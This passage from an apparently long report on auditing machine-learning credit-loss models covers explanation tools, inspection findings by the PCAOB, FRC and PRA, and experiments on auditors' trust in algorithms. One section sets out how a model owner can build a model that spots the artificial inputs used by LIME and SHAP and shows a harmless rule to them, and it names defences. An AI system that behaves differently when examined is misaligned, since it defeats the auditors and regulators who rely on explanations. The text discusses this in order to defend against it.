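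An explanation can be unstable even when the allowance is stable. If two measures of arrears are nearly identical, a retrained model may switch from one to the other and give almost the same PDs. If the average PD stays at 3.0% through ten retrainings while the ranking of the inputs keeps changing, the auditor has more reason to distrust the ranking than the average PD.

### When management supplies the explanation

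None of these experiments involved anyone trying to mislead the tools. In an audit, management often supplies the chart that supports its own figure.

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model's owner could make both LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations. These tools explain a model by running it on artificial customers, some of whom have combinations of characteristics that no real customer has. An owner can build a model that detects artificial customers and applies a harmless rule to them but a different rule to real customers, so that the explanation describes only the harmless rule.

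Bordt and colleagues made a broader criticism in 2022. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, explanations produced after the fact are ambiguous and open to manipulation, and cannot supply a unique, truthful reason for a decision, so they do not work when the parties have opposing interests. Several explanations may be defensible, and the model's owner can choose among them without tampering with the model.

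The two-input example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose management compares the customer with someone who has arrears but low card use, and whose PD is therefore 6%. Card use then accounts for the whole 9-point rise to 15%. A bank with doubtful arrears records could use this chart, in which every number would be correct, to argue that arrears hardly affect its PDs.

Researchers have since proposed defences, such as generating more realistic artificial customers and checking whether a model treats them differently from real ones. These defences make deception harder but do not rule it out. An auditor with full access can do better by exporting the trees, running separate software on them and choosing the reference group. Retraining the model from the documented data and settings should also expose a hidden rule for artificial customers, because the new trees would not match the bank's.

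Deliberately deceptive models are probably much rarer than charts chosen to make a model look good. But running SHAP on a sample of customers takes little work compared with the rest of the audit, so an auditor has little reason to rely on management's analysis. The exception is a vendor's model that the auditor can only query. The auditor can still choose which customers to submit, but cannot inspect the code that produces the outputs.

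### A theory of oversight through explanations

If explanations lose information and model owners can influence them, a regulator might prefer to ban complex models. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, studied that choice mathematically. In their model, a lender chooses a formula for predicting default, and a regulator with different preferences sets limits on it. The regulator cannot process the whole formula and sees only an explanation, which is a linear regression of the predictions on a few chosen variables.

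If the lender minimises squared prediction error and the regulator knows how borrowers' characteristics relate to repayment, the regulator can dictate the part of the lender's formula that appears in the explanation. The lender will choose the rest to suit itself. Alternatively, the regulator can allow only a simple formula based on a few variables and control all of it.

Let *f* be the lender's preferred prediction, *fᴾ* the regulator's, and *xβ* the best linear summary using the chosen variables. The regulator does better by allowing a complex model with an explanation if

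**min E[(f − fᴾ − xβ)²] < min E[(fᴾ − xβ)²]**

The left side is the part of the disagreement that the explanation does not capture. The right side is the accuracy the regulator gives up by requiring a simple formula. A ban on complexity makes sense only when the left side is larger.

For example, suppose a tenth of a bank's customers have a payment holiday, which raises their PD by 6 percentage points, but the bank would prefer a model that adds only 2. The explanation covers the average PD and the effect of arrears, which are unrelated to payment holidays. If the auditor could make the bank get both right, its PDs would be 3.6 points too low for customers with payment holidays and 0.4 points too high for everyone else, an average squared error of 1.44. A simple model based only on arrears would be 5.4 points too low and 0.6 points too high, an error of 3.24, so the complex model is more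 accurate even though the bank has biased it.

Adding payment holidays to the explanation would eliminate the error. The theory's main practical lesson is that the regulator gains most from variables that capture the misconduct it fears, even if they explain little of the model as a whole. Most explanation software instead picks the variables that best summarise the model's average behaviour.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested explanation tools on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012, using boosted trees and more than 500 variables. Without limits, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than applicants from ethnic or racial minorities. The gap fell to 0.9 points when the regulator used an explanation based on the most informative variables, and almost to zero with one targeted at group differences. Forcing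 the lender to use a very simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made its predictions considerably worse. In a second test, the regulator cared about accuracy in a downturn, and regulated complex models again did better than simple ones.

The downturn case is closer to an auditor's concerns. An auditor who fears that the bank has understated recession losses should ask which inputs drive the difference between the recession PD and the central PD. If the auditor is concerned that too few loans move to stage 2, the explanation should cover the change in PD since the bank made each loan. A chart of the inputs that matter most on average may miss both problems.

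The theory applies less well to the total allowance. In the payment holiday example, the average PD was right only because the auditor knew the correct figure and could impose it. Real auditors have to estimate that figure, which is much of their task.

### Why an explanation cannot confirm the level of losses

SHAP explains how a model gets from its base value to its output. *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management* (2021) describes the base value as what the model would predict if the customer's characteristics were unknown. The base value comes from the model's own predictions, so it will be too low if those predictions are too low.

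In the earlier recoding example, the boosted model started with a base score of −3.5, and its trees added 0.5 for one customer, giving a total of −3.0 and a PD of 4.7%. Suppose −3.5 is the correct base score but the bank uses −3.9. The customer's total then falls to −3.4 and the PD to 3.2%.

SHAP software often explains boosted trees in these same score units. The trees have not changed, so every customer's SHAP values stay the same, as does the ranking of inputs. Permutation importance based on AUC does not change either, because the customers remain in the same order. But if every customer in the card portfolio had the average PD of 3.0%, the error would reduce that PD to about 2.0% and the allowance from £105m to about £71m. None of the charts would show this £34m difference, which is well above the £20m materiality threshold.

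The software also reports the base value, so the auditor can see that it has fallen, but needs a back-test to judge whether the new value is wrong. If the software reports contributions in percentage points, they get smaller, but the auditor cannot tell from the chart which size is correct.

Even accurate explanations usually leave out the reasons behind a relationship. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023) criticizes a system that used Shapley values to explain companies' default risk for identifying which variables influenced the estimate but not why they did. An auditor who learns that long-standing customers have lower PDs still does not know whether loyalty will predict repayment in a recession.

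### What explanations can find

Explanations are more useful for finding faults. An auditor can plot each input's contribution against its value and look for relationships that make no sense. If PD falls as arrears grow from one month to three, the bank may have coded the field incorrectly or trained the model on too few customers with serious arrears. Nair and colleagues list steady relationships, such as PD rising with arrears, among the desirable properties of a lending model.

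An implausibly high importance score for one input can reveal that the model uses information recorded after the default, a problem called leakage. If a field called "account status" accounts for 60% of total importance, the auditor should find out when the bank updates it. If staff change it only after a default, the model has learned to recognise defaults that had already happened. The code review described earlier could miss this, because a program can process a badly timed field without producing an error.

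A model may also rely heavily on whether a value is missing. That can be legitimate, since people with no credit history often have blank fields, but it may mean that the records from one branch or product are incomplete. The auditor can trace a few of the affected accounts to find out which is the case.

Explanations also help the auditor decide where to test the data, provided the software groups related inputs. They can narrow down a problem that another test has found. If a back-test shows 350 more defaults than the model predicted, mostly among new customers, the auditor can compare how much each input contributes to the predictions for new and existing customers. The comparison might show that the model treats a short credit history as neutral. Correcting that and rerunning the model would show the effect on the allowance in pounds.

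## What inspectors and supervisors found

Auditors can apply good tests badly. Audit regulators check for this by inspecting some finished audits each year, and their reports are the fullest public record of how auditors test loss allowances in practice. Bank supervisors also collect evidence, partly by asking auditors what they have seen at the banks.

### How an audit inspection works

PCAOB inspectors review an audit after the auditor has signed the opinion. They read the auditor's working papers, which record its tests and conclusions, but look at only part of each audit. The PCAOB explains in *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) that inspectors generally choose areas that are complex, significant or often deficient. A bank's loss allowance usually fits all three descriptions.

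The PCAOB's public reports list the most serious findings in Part I.A. A finding there means the PCAOB believes the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still be right, but inspectors often cannot tell because they have no direct access to the company's managers or books. They see only what the auditor kept and what the company published.

Inspection findings measure an audit team's record-keeping as well as its testing, because an inspector can only read about the bank's model, while the auditor can run it. If the team recoded a 500-tree model and kept only a note that the results agreed, an inspector could fairly call the test unsupported, even if the team did it perfectly.

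In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality presents the American audit profession's view that deficiencies rarely lead to restated accounts. Of the 312 audits reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025, only one led to a restatement. That is somewhat reassuring, but one would also expect a low number if inspectors cannot examine a company's books themselves. Someone inside the company, or its auditor, has to go back and find the error.

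Failure rates also depend on which audits the inspectors pick. Of the 64 KPMG audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025, it chose 48 for their risk, 12 at random and four for a team that studies emerging topics. It warns that the 64 are not a representative sample. Readers might therefore infer that the failure rate for all of KPMG's audits is lower than the 13% found in the inspected ones. Combining the KPMG figures with those in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) gives a rough test of this.

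| Inspection year | Deficient audits among those chosen for risk | Deficient audits among the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 of 85 (24%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| 2024 | 21 of 96 (22%) | 1 of 31 (3%) |
| 2025 | 11 of 96 (11%) | 0 of 32 (0%) |

The inference holds for 2024 and 2025 but not for 2023, when the two rates were the same. The numbers in the last column are small. Inspectors also concentrated on the difficult parts of those audits, so even this column does not show how often auditors fail in ordinary work.

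### How often work on the allowance is deficient

The PCAOB staff paper *Bank Financial Reporting Audits* (2024) states that inspectors have historically found more deficiencies in testing of the allowance than in any other area of bank audits. It gives no rate, but the KPMG and Deloitte reports do.

| Inspection year | KPMG | Deloitte | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 9 |
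| 2024 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 13 |
| 2025 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 10 |

Over the three years, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 11 of the 32 audits in which they examined the allowance, or about a third. They examined revenue most often, and found serious deficiencies in 21 of those 262 audits, or 8%. The PCAOB cautions against comparing such figures without reading the individual findings. The 32 companies also may not all be banks, since other businesses record expected losses on money they are owed. Even so, the gap is wide enough to support the staff's statement that the allowance is unusually hard to audit well.

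The drop to one in ten in 2025 could be due to chance. If the underlying rate had not changed since 2024, a fall at least that large would occur about one time in 13. The single deficient audit in 2025 concerned KPMG's testing of controls over the allowance. The firm's 2023 deficiencies had included controls over model validation.

### The dispute over the 2025 results

The overall share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the four largest US firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, though at least one former insider doubts these results. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a single year.

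George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel, explained his doubts in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026. He calculates that the rate for 2025 would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued. He would also have expected the rate to fall more slowly as it approached zero, but it fell faster. He puts the probability that random variation explains the overall fall at 1 in 14,000.

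Kramer suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Firms can challenge draft findings before publication, first with the board and then with the SEC. In the previous year, all four firms' reports had the same date. This time the dates ran from 21 May for KPMG and Deloitte to 22 July for EY, which Kramer thinks may reflect successful challenges. He thinks the board is more likely than the SEC to have intervened, because the PCAOB normally publishes a redacted report during an SEC review and none appeared. He admits that he is speculating about a confidential process.

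The probability he gives rules out less than it seems to, because it is calculated as if inspectors drew audits at random each year. They choose most audits for risk, so a different mix of clients could lower the rate even if neither auditors nor inspectors changed. Kramer also lists inspection methods among the possible causes.

Other figures fit his theory only in part. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) covers all 780 audits that inspectors reviewed that year. The overall rate fell from 38% to 23%. At US firms outside the global networks that audit more than 100 listed companies, it fell from 52% to 18%, although such firms have far less political influence than the largest four. At foreign firms within the global networks, it rose from 24% to 26%, although general leniency would be expected to lower it. In the KPMG and Deloitte figures above,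 the rate for audits not chosen for risk fell steeply in 2024, in reports that the previous board issued. However, the most surprising improvement was at other firms.

EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from investing $1 billion in technology and staff. In October the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said that the board was "working to identify the factors that produced these results", but he neither accepted nor rejected Kramer's explanation. The draft reports would show whether the board removed any findings. Kramer suggests that CLS Blue Sky Blog readers who sit on a bank's audit committee ask their auditor for the drafts, and the PCAOB's rules do not stop firms from sharing them with clients.

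International results have moved the other way. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its members each year about their inspections of listed companies' audits. According to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, findings had generally declined since the survey began in 2014, but the number of audits with at least one finding has increased since 2022. The 2025 survey showed a one percent rise over 2024, and IFIAR asked the six largest networks to find out why. These results don't contradict the American figures, because regulators in different countries inspect different audits by different methods, but they make a sudden worldwide improvement in auditing technique an unlikely explanation for those figures.

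The PCAOB may also soon change how it picks audits to inspect. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis wants inspectors to use each firm's own assessment of which clients and areas are risky. The firms know their clients well, and the change could allow more inspections. But an audit team that does not understand a boosted model may also fail to see that it is risky, and inspectors who rely on the firm's assessment would then be less likely to examine it.

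### Where the testing was strong and where it was weak

The FRC's 2023 review of the four largest audit firms in Britain gives the most detailed account of what auditors did wrong, which deficiency rates do not show. It drew on the firms' methods, one bank audit from each for the year 2021, and observations from the FRC's other inspections. The FRC chose the four audits separately from its normal inspection cycle and gave examples of good and poor work without counting them, so the review does not show how common the failings were.

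**Choosing which models to test.** A large bank may have dozens of loss models, and an auditor must decide which ones need detailed work. The best teams assessed every model and measured how much each component contributed to the allowance, portfolio by portfolio. Weaker teams dropped models from their testing without enough evidence that they were unimportant. Some also judged many assumptions immaterial individually without showing that they were immaterial together. If materiality is £20m for the invented card lender, five untested models that could each be wrong by £5m are together a material risk, because their errors could add up to £25m.

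Most of the firms' methods include no minimum procedures for auditing IFRS 9 balances. The FRC accepts that auditors must adapt their work to each bank but argues that a minimum would make audit quality more consistent. Without one, a team auditing its first boosted model must decide for itself how much testing is enough.

The FRC praised audit teams that tested a large proportion of models by recoding them or rebuilding parts of them. In one audit, the audit firm's credit modellers built a challenger model for a highly judgemental post-model adjustment, using assumptions they developed or obtained independently. They ran it on management's data, got a different figure and used the difference to question management.

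In another audit, the team and its experts challenged the bank's approach to economic scenarios, so management recorded an additional adjustment. The team then audited that adjustment and found further differences. This is one of the few published cases showing that an audit changed an allowance. Inspection reports usually describe whether the auditor collected enough evidence, but rarely whether that evidence affected the accounts.

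In inspections outside the four audits, the FRC found some much weaker code reviews, in which teams had not assessed whether the bank's code followed its own IFRS 9 method. For example, if the method defines default as 90 days late but the programmer entered 120, the program would run without errors and produce reasonable-looking results, but it would count too few defaults. A reviewer who reads only the code would miss this mistake because the code doesn't show that the threshold should be 90 days.

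This error would do more damage in a boosted model, because the definition of default determines what every tree learns. But it is just as easy to catch, because the definition appears in the short program that prepares the training data, and the auditor can compare it with the documentation without reading the trees.

**Moving loans between stages.** Several teams used automated tools to repeat the staging of every loan in a portfolio, which removes sampling uncertainty. The FRC found that teams paid less attention to whether managers had overridden the result, either by moving loans by hand or by changing the data used by the staging rule. The firms' guidance on overrides was also limited.

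Overrides can be material. Suppose the card lender's rule flags £300m of loans as significantly riskier, but managers keep them in stage 1. If 12-month losses on those loans are 3% and lifetime losses are 10%, the allowance is £21m too low. An automated tool would find this if managers had moved the loans by hand, because the recorded stage would not match the rule. If they had changed the customers' risk scores instead, the tool would use the altered scores and put every loan in the same wrong stage, so the auditor has to trace the scores to their source.

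**Testing the economic forecasts.** The FRC found limited evidence that audit teams understood how losses respond to the economy. In its example, property values fall by 5% but the allowance rises by only 1%. This may be reasonable if, for instance, most borrowers paid large deposits, but a tree-based model can also respond weakly because the forecast falls outside the range of its training data. Auditors can't tell which explanation applies unless they ask.

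Management's adjustments to the model's output are usually highly subjective, and the FRC notes that they occasionally contribute more to the loss charge than the models do. Some audit teams did not check whether an adjustment counted an event that the economic scenarios already covered. Others had little evidence that the adjustments addressed all the weaknesses the bank had found in its own monitoring. If a bank's monitoring shows that the PD model underestimates defaults among new customers and no adjustment corrects for this, the auditor needs to know why.

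The FRC criticised audit teams that tested whether records were accurate but not whether any were missing. PCAOB staff criticised several teams that had not evaluated the accuracy and completeness of the data behind their tests, including data they sent to their own specialist. A specialist might then build a well-designed challenger model using a file that leaves out a tenth of the borrowers.

Both regulators said audits were better when credit modellers and economists took part from the start. The FRC also found cases where the modellers' work was so poorly connected to the rest of the audit that nobody could show the team had challenged every material assumption.

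After several American banks failed in early 2023, the PCAOB surveyed firms about 325 bank audits, nearly all for 2022. More than 95% of the audits had used a specialist, but mainly to value collateral and securities, so the figure gives little idea of how many included someone who could examine a credit model, let alone a boosted one.

The same survey found that more than 70% of the audit teams had not identified a risk of material misstatement from rising interest rates. A few firms treated the rise as a business matter that did not directly affect the accounts. The PCAOB also saw teams that assessed risk early in the year and never revisited the assessment as rates rose. Past losses become a poor guide to future losses when conditions change like this, so a team that misses the change is likely to test the wrong things in a loss model.

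### Relying on the bank's validation report

In a finding especially relevant to opaque models, the PCAOB's 2024 paper reports that some auditors tested the bank's controls over its main assumptions by doing little more than reading the bank's own validation reports and related documents. PCAOB staff considered this inadequate because it did not give the auditors a sufficient understanding of how the bank had developed the assumptions, what the validators had done to check the model, or what judgements the people responsible for the control had made.

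Auditors are allowed to rely on validation, so the failure lies in how they tested it. Validators may report that they checked the card model's PDs against later defaults and found them satisfactory. To rely on that, the auditor needs to know which accounts they included, what gap between predicted and actual defaults they would have accepted, and what happened when a result exceeded it. The auditor can also repeat the comparison. If the validators had used the bank's standard file, which left out accounts sold to debt collectors, their conclusion would be wrong, and the auditor could not tell that from the report.

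Similar problems affected other controls. Some auditors relied on a senior executive's or credit committee's review of the entire allowance, and tested that review by reading minutes too brief to show what anyone had examined. Some auditors tested controls over the qualitative factors banks add for economic conditions only by questioning management, reading policies, tracing figures to their source or comparing adjustments with those of earlier periods. They did not test whether the bank's reviewers had properly considered the factors.

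The better auditors looked for evidence beyond a signature. They found out which results had triggered an investigation, followed the investigation to its end, and used specialists to assess the controls over models. Some sat in on the bank's credit review meetings. The FRC also commended teams that repeated the bank's validation and monitoring tests and reconciled their conclusions with management's.

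Auditors are probably more tempted to rely on reading the validators' report when the model is opaque. If the model has 500 trees, the report and its charts may be the only parts of the file the auditor can follow, so the auditor gives them more weight than the evidence behind them justifies. But validation reports on boosted models also tend to contain more test results and less theory. That should help a conscientious auditor, because anyone with the data can repeat a test, while assessing a theoretical argument means judging whether the validators reasoned well.

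### What supervisors learn from auditors

Each year the auditors of the largest British banks and building societies send written answers to questions from the PRA, which supervises these firms. The PRA then writes to the firms' chief financial officers about the general findings. For the 2024 letter, *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL and climate risk*, the PRA asked how far the banks had adopted the "high quality practices" for expected credit losses that it had set out in 2019 and 2022.

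The PRA's main message was that model risk remained high. It told banks to question whether their post-model adjustments were complete, including for borrowers who would struggle to afford or refinance their loans at higher interest rates, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA Dear CFO letter thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL* (2024). The concern is that banks may have missed some adjustments, whereas auditors often spend their time questioning the ones management has already listed.

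A year later, Bailey (2025), writing for the PRA in *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)*, stressed the importance of recognising changes in credit risk promptly. Model risk was still elevated, and Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA Dear CFO letter thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL* (2025) adds that the PRA wanted banks to challenge how well their processes respond to new risks. One reason, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA issues Dear CFO letter on IFRS 9 expected credit losses* (2025), is that today's credit risks differ from those existing models were built to capture.

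That last concern is stronger for machine learning models. A bank can sometimes adapt a regression to new conditions by changing one weight, and the auditor can assess its argument for the change. A boosted model has no single weight to change, so the bank must either retrain it on data that do not yet exist or add an overlay, which is an adjustment made outside the model. A bank that replaces its regressions with boosted trees may therefore depend more on overlays when conditions change, and the auditor would have to spend more time on them.

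The PRA's letters have an advantage over inspection findings because they draw on answers from auditors, who have spent months inside the bank with access to its data and staff. The PRA can also compare answers from several firms about several banks. But auditors can report only what they noticed, so if an audit team missed a flaw in a PD model, its answer will omit it too.

The EBA's 2023 review of IFRS 9 practice in the European Union covered the adjustments banks make to their models' output and the variation in PDs between banks. Supervisors can collect PDs for similar borrowers from many banks, which the auditor of one bank usually cannot do. As with comparisons of whole allowances, an unusually low PD gives the auditor a reason to investigate further but does not show that the bank is wrong.

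### How far the findings apply to machine learning

In these findings, inspectors do not distinguish machine learning from other models. PCAOB staff write about "complex models" in their 2024 paper without mentioning machine learning. The PCAOB's reports on individual firms classify deficiencies by area of the accounts, and the FRC arranged its review by nine elements of an IFRS 9 audit. Inspectors may have criticised the testing of a boosted model, but a reader could not identify that criticism from these documents.

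The findings about scope, missing data, overrides and adjustments should apply almost unchanged to machine learning models. A team that does not check whether every account reached the model makes the same mistake whether the model has ten weights or 500 trees. These failings make up much of what the two regulators describe, so an audit firm wanting to improve its work on machine learning models could begin by doing ordinary audit checks properly.

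Inspection findings about auditors' understanding of models probably understate how difficult opaque models are to audit. PCAOB staff want auditors to know how the bank arrived at its assumptions. With boosted trees, the developers may be unable to justify a relationship except by saying that the training data produced it. If auditors often relied on the validation report when they could have questioned the reasoning behind a model, they may do so more often when the developers can explain less of it.

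The FRC's examples of strong work included automated tests of whole portfolios and independent recalculation. Both suit a trained model whose arithmetic is simple and repetitive. A firm with the right staff could recode a boosted model and check its output for every customer, more completely than auditors used to check a spreadsheet.

However, the staff are not evenly distributed. Jha reports that in 2025 inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they reviewed at the four largest US firms, and in 32% at firms outside the global networks with 100 or fewer listed clients. The gap is large even if the 8% figure is too low. A small lender that buys a machine learning score is more likely to have one of these smaller auditors. It may also have few validation records, and its vendor may withhold the code. Checks on an opaque model are probably weakest at lenders like this one, but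 the published findings give the most detail about large banks and large audit firms.

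## Studies of how auditors judge estimates made by algorithms

Inspection reports describe what auditors failed to do but rarely explain why. Researchers have looked for reasons by interviewing auditors and by running experiments in which groups of auditors work through versions of an invented case that differ in some detail. In most of the experiments on AI, the AI belongs to the audit firm. Few, if any, experiments have asked auditors to judge a client's opaque model, so most of the findings apply to a bank's loss model only by analogy.

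### Verifying management's figure

Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors to find out why problems with auditing estimates persisted. The auditors tended to verify management's estimate piece by piece instead of forming their own view of the whole, a habit that predates machine learning. Griffith and colleagues attribute this to institutional pressures. Working through a checklist feels comfortable, but it makes auditors more likely to overlook contrary evidence or explain it away.

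In the invented card portfolio, an auditor could match the £5bn balance to the ledger, the 3.0% average PD to the model's output and the 70% LGD to the bank's recovery records without ever asking why the allowance had not risen with arrears. An opaque model may encourage this habit, because recoding the model and getting an exact match looks like stronger evidence than it is.

Twenty-four interviews can't show how common the habit is, but the PCAOB has criticized similar behavior in teams that did little more than read the bank's validation report. Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015) tested a remedy in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*. They put some auditors in a deliberative mindset, in which people weigh the considerations on each side before deciding, and these auditors were better at identifying unreasonable estimates.

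### An experiment on a bank's allowance

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment closest to expected credit losses. The researchers used a bank's allowance for loan losses as their case and tested for algorithm aversion, the tendency to give a computer's advice less weight than identical advice from a person. Psychologists had already found this tendency in tasks as different as forecasting share prices and recommending jokes.

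The study's working paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the 170 participants were audit seniors at the four largest firms, with four years' experience on average. Each played the auditor in charge of auditing Heartland National Bank, an invented client. Evidence from the audit firm suggested that the bank's allowance was $28m too low. The bank and the firm disagreed about the value of property that borrowers had pledged as collateral. Both accepted that old valuations needed to rise with the market, but the bank had raised them by more than the firm had.

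The researchers told some auditors that the firm's evidence came from its valuation specialists and others that it came from Amadeus, the firm's own AI system. The evidence and the firm's endorsement of it were the same in both cases. The researchers also varied how the bank had updated its property values. In one version, the bank uniformly applied published price indices, which the published paper calls relatively objective inputs. In the other, the bank relied on the judgement of loan officers and credit analysts. The auditors then proposed an adjustment to the allowance.

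| Source of the firm's evidence | Average adjustment, bank's inputs subjective | Average adjustment, bank's inputs objective |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $22.1m | $19.8m |
| AI system | $19.9m | $11.2m |

When the bank's inputs looked objective, auditors with evidence from the AI system proposed 40% of the full $28m, compared with 71% for those with evidence from people. When the inputs were subjective, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

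Auditors should have been more suspicious of the objective inputs, because the bank had used only two of the three available price indices, the two that gave the highest property values. Auditors rated the bank's evidence more highly when its process was uniform, whether the contrary evidence came from people or from AI. But a high opinion of the bank's evidence reduced their adjustments more when the contrary evidence came from AI.

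The evidence that the aversion to AI depended on whether the inputs were objective is fragile. The researchers excluded 29 people who answered questions about the case incorrectly, 12 of them from the group with the AI system and objective inputs. When they included all 29, the interaction between the two factors was no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of the participants had used AI on an audit, so some of the aversion may have been unfamiliarity. Participants also doubted the AI system's expertise more than the human specialists', although the main result held after the researchers controlled for this.

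Human specialists do not always persuade auditors either. The working paper cites later interview research by Griffith suggesting that auditors sometimes discount or even alter specialists' evidence when it conflicts with their own view. An audit firm that hires a good credit modeller therefore still has to make sure that its auditors do not discount or alter the modeller's findings in this way.

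### How a description changes trust

Auditors may discount AI partly because they know little about how it reached its answer. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, tested this with 98 audit managers. The managers considered a case in which the firm's evidence showed an insurance claims reserve to be $28m too low. Some received a memo briefly outlining the method and assumptions behind that evidence, and others received a thorough explanation.

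With the brief memo, managers proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence came from AI than when it came from a human specialist. With the thorough memo, they relied more on the AI and less on the specialist, so that they relied on both about equally. Commerford and Holman argue that people with little to examine fall back on simple cues, such as whether the adviser is human, and that more detail lets them think about the evidence itself.

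This suggests that a bank or an audit firm could reduce resistance to a model by documenting it better. But the researchers varied only the amount of detail and kept the underlying evidence the same, so the experiment can't show whether detail helps an auditor spot a bad estimate. A thorough but misleading memo might also lead a manager to rely more on AI.

Whether an algorithm is described as able to learn also affects auditors' trust in it. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, ran two experiments comparing a "static" algorithm, whose method stays fixed, with a "learning" one that adapts. In the first, 100 auditors with an average of 7.5 years' experience considered an oil and gas company's patent for drilling technology. The company had written down the patent by $13.2m, and the audit firm's system implied a further write-down of $10.5m. To vary the uncertainty,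 the researchers showed some auditors volatile, widely differing forecasts of natural gas prices and showed others steadier ones.

In the second experiment, 145 business graduates recruited online first valued the patent themselves. They then saw an estimate from their own company's system, which the researchers always set 20% below the participant's own figure, and could revise their answer. The researchers measured each revision as a weight from 0 (ignoring the system) to 1 (adopting its figure). For example, someone who started at $10m, saw $8m and moved to $8.5m gave the system a weight of 0.75.

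| Measure | Uncertainty | Static algorithm | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' average adjustment | Lower | $6.7m | $5.7m |
| Auditors' average adjustment | Higher | $5.0m | $6.6m |
| Weight given by business graduates | Lower | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Weight given by business graduates | Higher | 0.63 | 0.75 |

In both experiments, people preferred the learning algorithm when uncertainty was high. The evidence is only suggestive, because Ulla and Commerford tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.09 and 0.07 for the two interactions, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The pattern also differed between the experiments, with higher uncertainty making auditors rely less on the static algorithm and graduates rely more on the learning one.

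The auditors' response to the static algorithm matches 2017 fieldwork by Cannon and Bedard, which Ulla and Commerford cite as evidence that auditors are less likely to adjust a client's estimate when it is very uncertain. Auditors may therefore challenge a bank's allowance less when it is uncertain, although that is when it could be most inaccurate.

Participants knew each algorithm only from the case's description and had no record of its accuracy. Ulla explains in Gies Business' *Study* (2025) that a firm's description of its system can significantly influence how far people rely on it. The word "learning" could easily mislead an auditor of loan losses. The credit-scoring models in the ECB's workshops did not keep learning after deployment, so in the experiment's terms they are static between updates, even if a bank's documents call them machine learning.

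### Auditors' skills, supervisors and tools

*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) traces some of auditors' AI aversion to their feelings about their own skills. The researchers asked experienced auditors to rank their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and data analytics and IT near the bottom. The researchers then had some write about their strongest skills and others about their weakest.

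Next, the auditors assessed a discount rate that management had proposed for a fair value estimate. The rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist always told them so. The researchers varied only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI. When the specialist had relied heavily on AI, auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave the advice less weight and thought the specialist less competent. Those who had written about their strongest skills did not react this way.

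A second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about what they noticed on their way to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-based advice more weight than this group did. Moone (2026), in *Study*, adds that the participants came from several major audit firms in the Netherlands and completed the task in person with pen and paper, which reduces the risk of distraction.

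Peecher and colleagues conclude that auditors who feel threatened by AI become less sceptical of management because they dismiss the specialist's warning. That conclusion is fair for a case in which the specialist was right. When AI-based advice is poor, auditors should discount it, and a writing exercise that makes them more receptive might do harm. Teaching auditors to run a back-test would give them a better reason to accept or reject the advice.

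Sophisticated tools can also strengthen the effect of pressure from supervisors. In an experiment described in Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*, a supervisor complained that auditors had been too sensitive to signs that an asset had lost value. Auditors with a more sophisticated tool were then more likely to believe that the supervisor would reward a conclusion the client preferred. When the supervisor complained that auditors had missed misstatements, the tool's sophistication made no difference. A partner who hints that the team has been too hard on a bank could therefore have more influence if the team has a sophisticated model to cite.

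*Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (2026) reports an experiment in which auditors were less likely to act on a warning sign of fraud if they had inherited the data test that found it than if they had helped develop the test. A short memo on how colleagues had developed the test reduced the difference. Audit firms often build tools centrally, so the team on a bank audit may also inherit its challenger model. An easy precaution would be to involve the team in choosing the model's inputs, or at least to explain the specialist's choices.

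### How the client's managers respond

An auditor who finds a problem still has to persuade the client to change the figure. Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie studied this with 115 financial executives, 62% of them chief executives, finance chiefs or controllers. The executives received background information on an invented company's patent, along with an auditor's estimate of its value, and then decided how far to move the initial valuation towards the auditor's figure (Wisconsin School of Business, *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?*, 2026).

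The researchers varied whether the company used AI or human specialists for its own reporting, and whether the auditor's estimate came from AI or a person. Executives at companies without AI rated AI and human audit estimates as about equally reasonable. At companies with AI, executives moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when it came from AI, a difference of $1,045,391 in the value of the patent.

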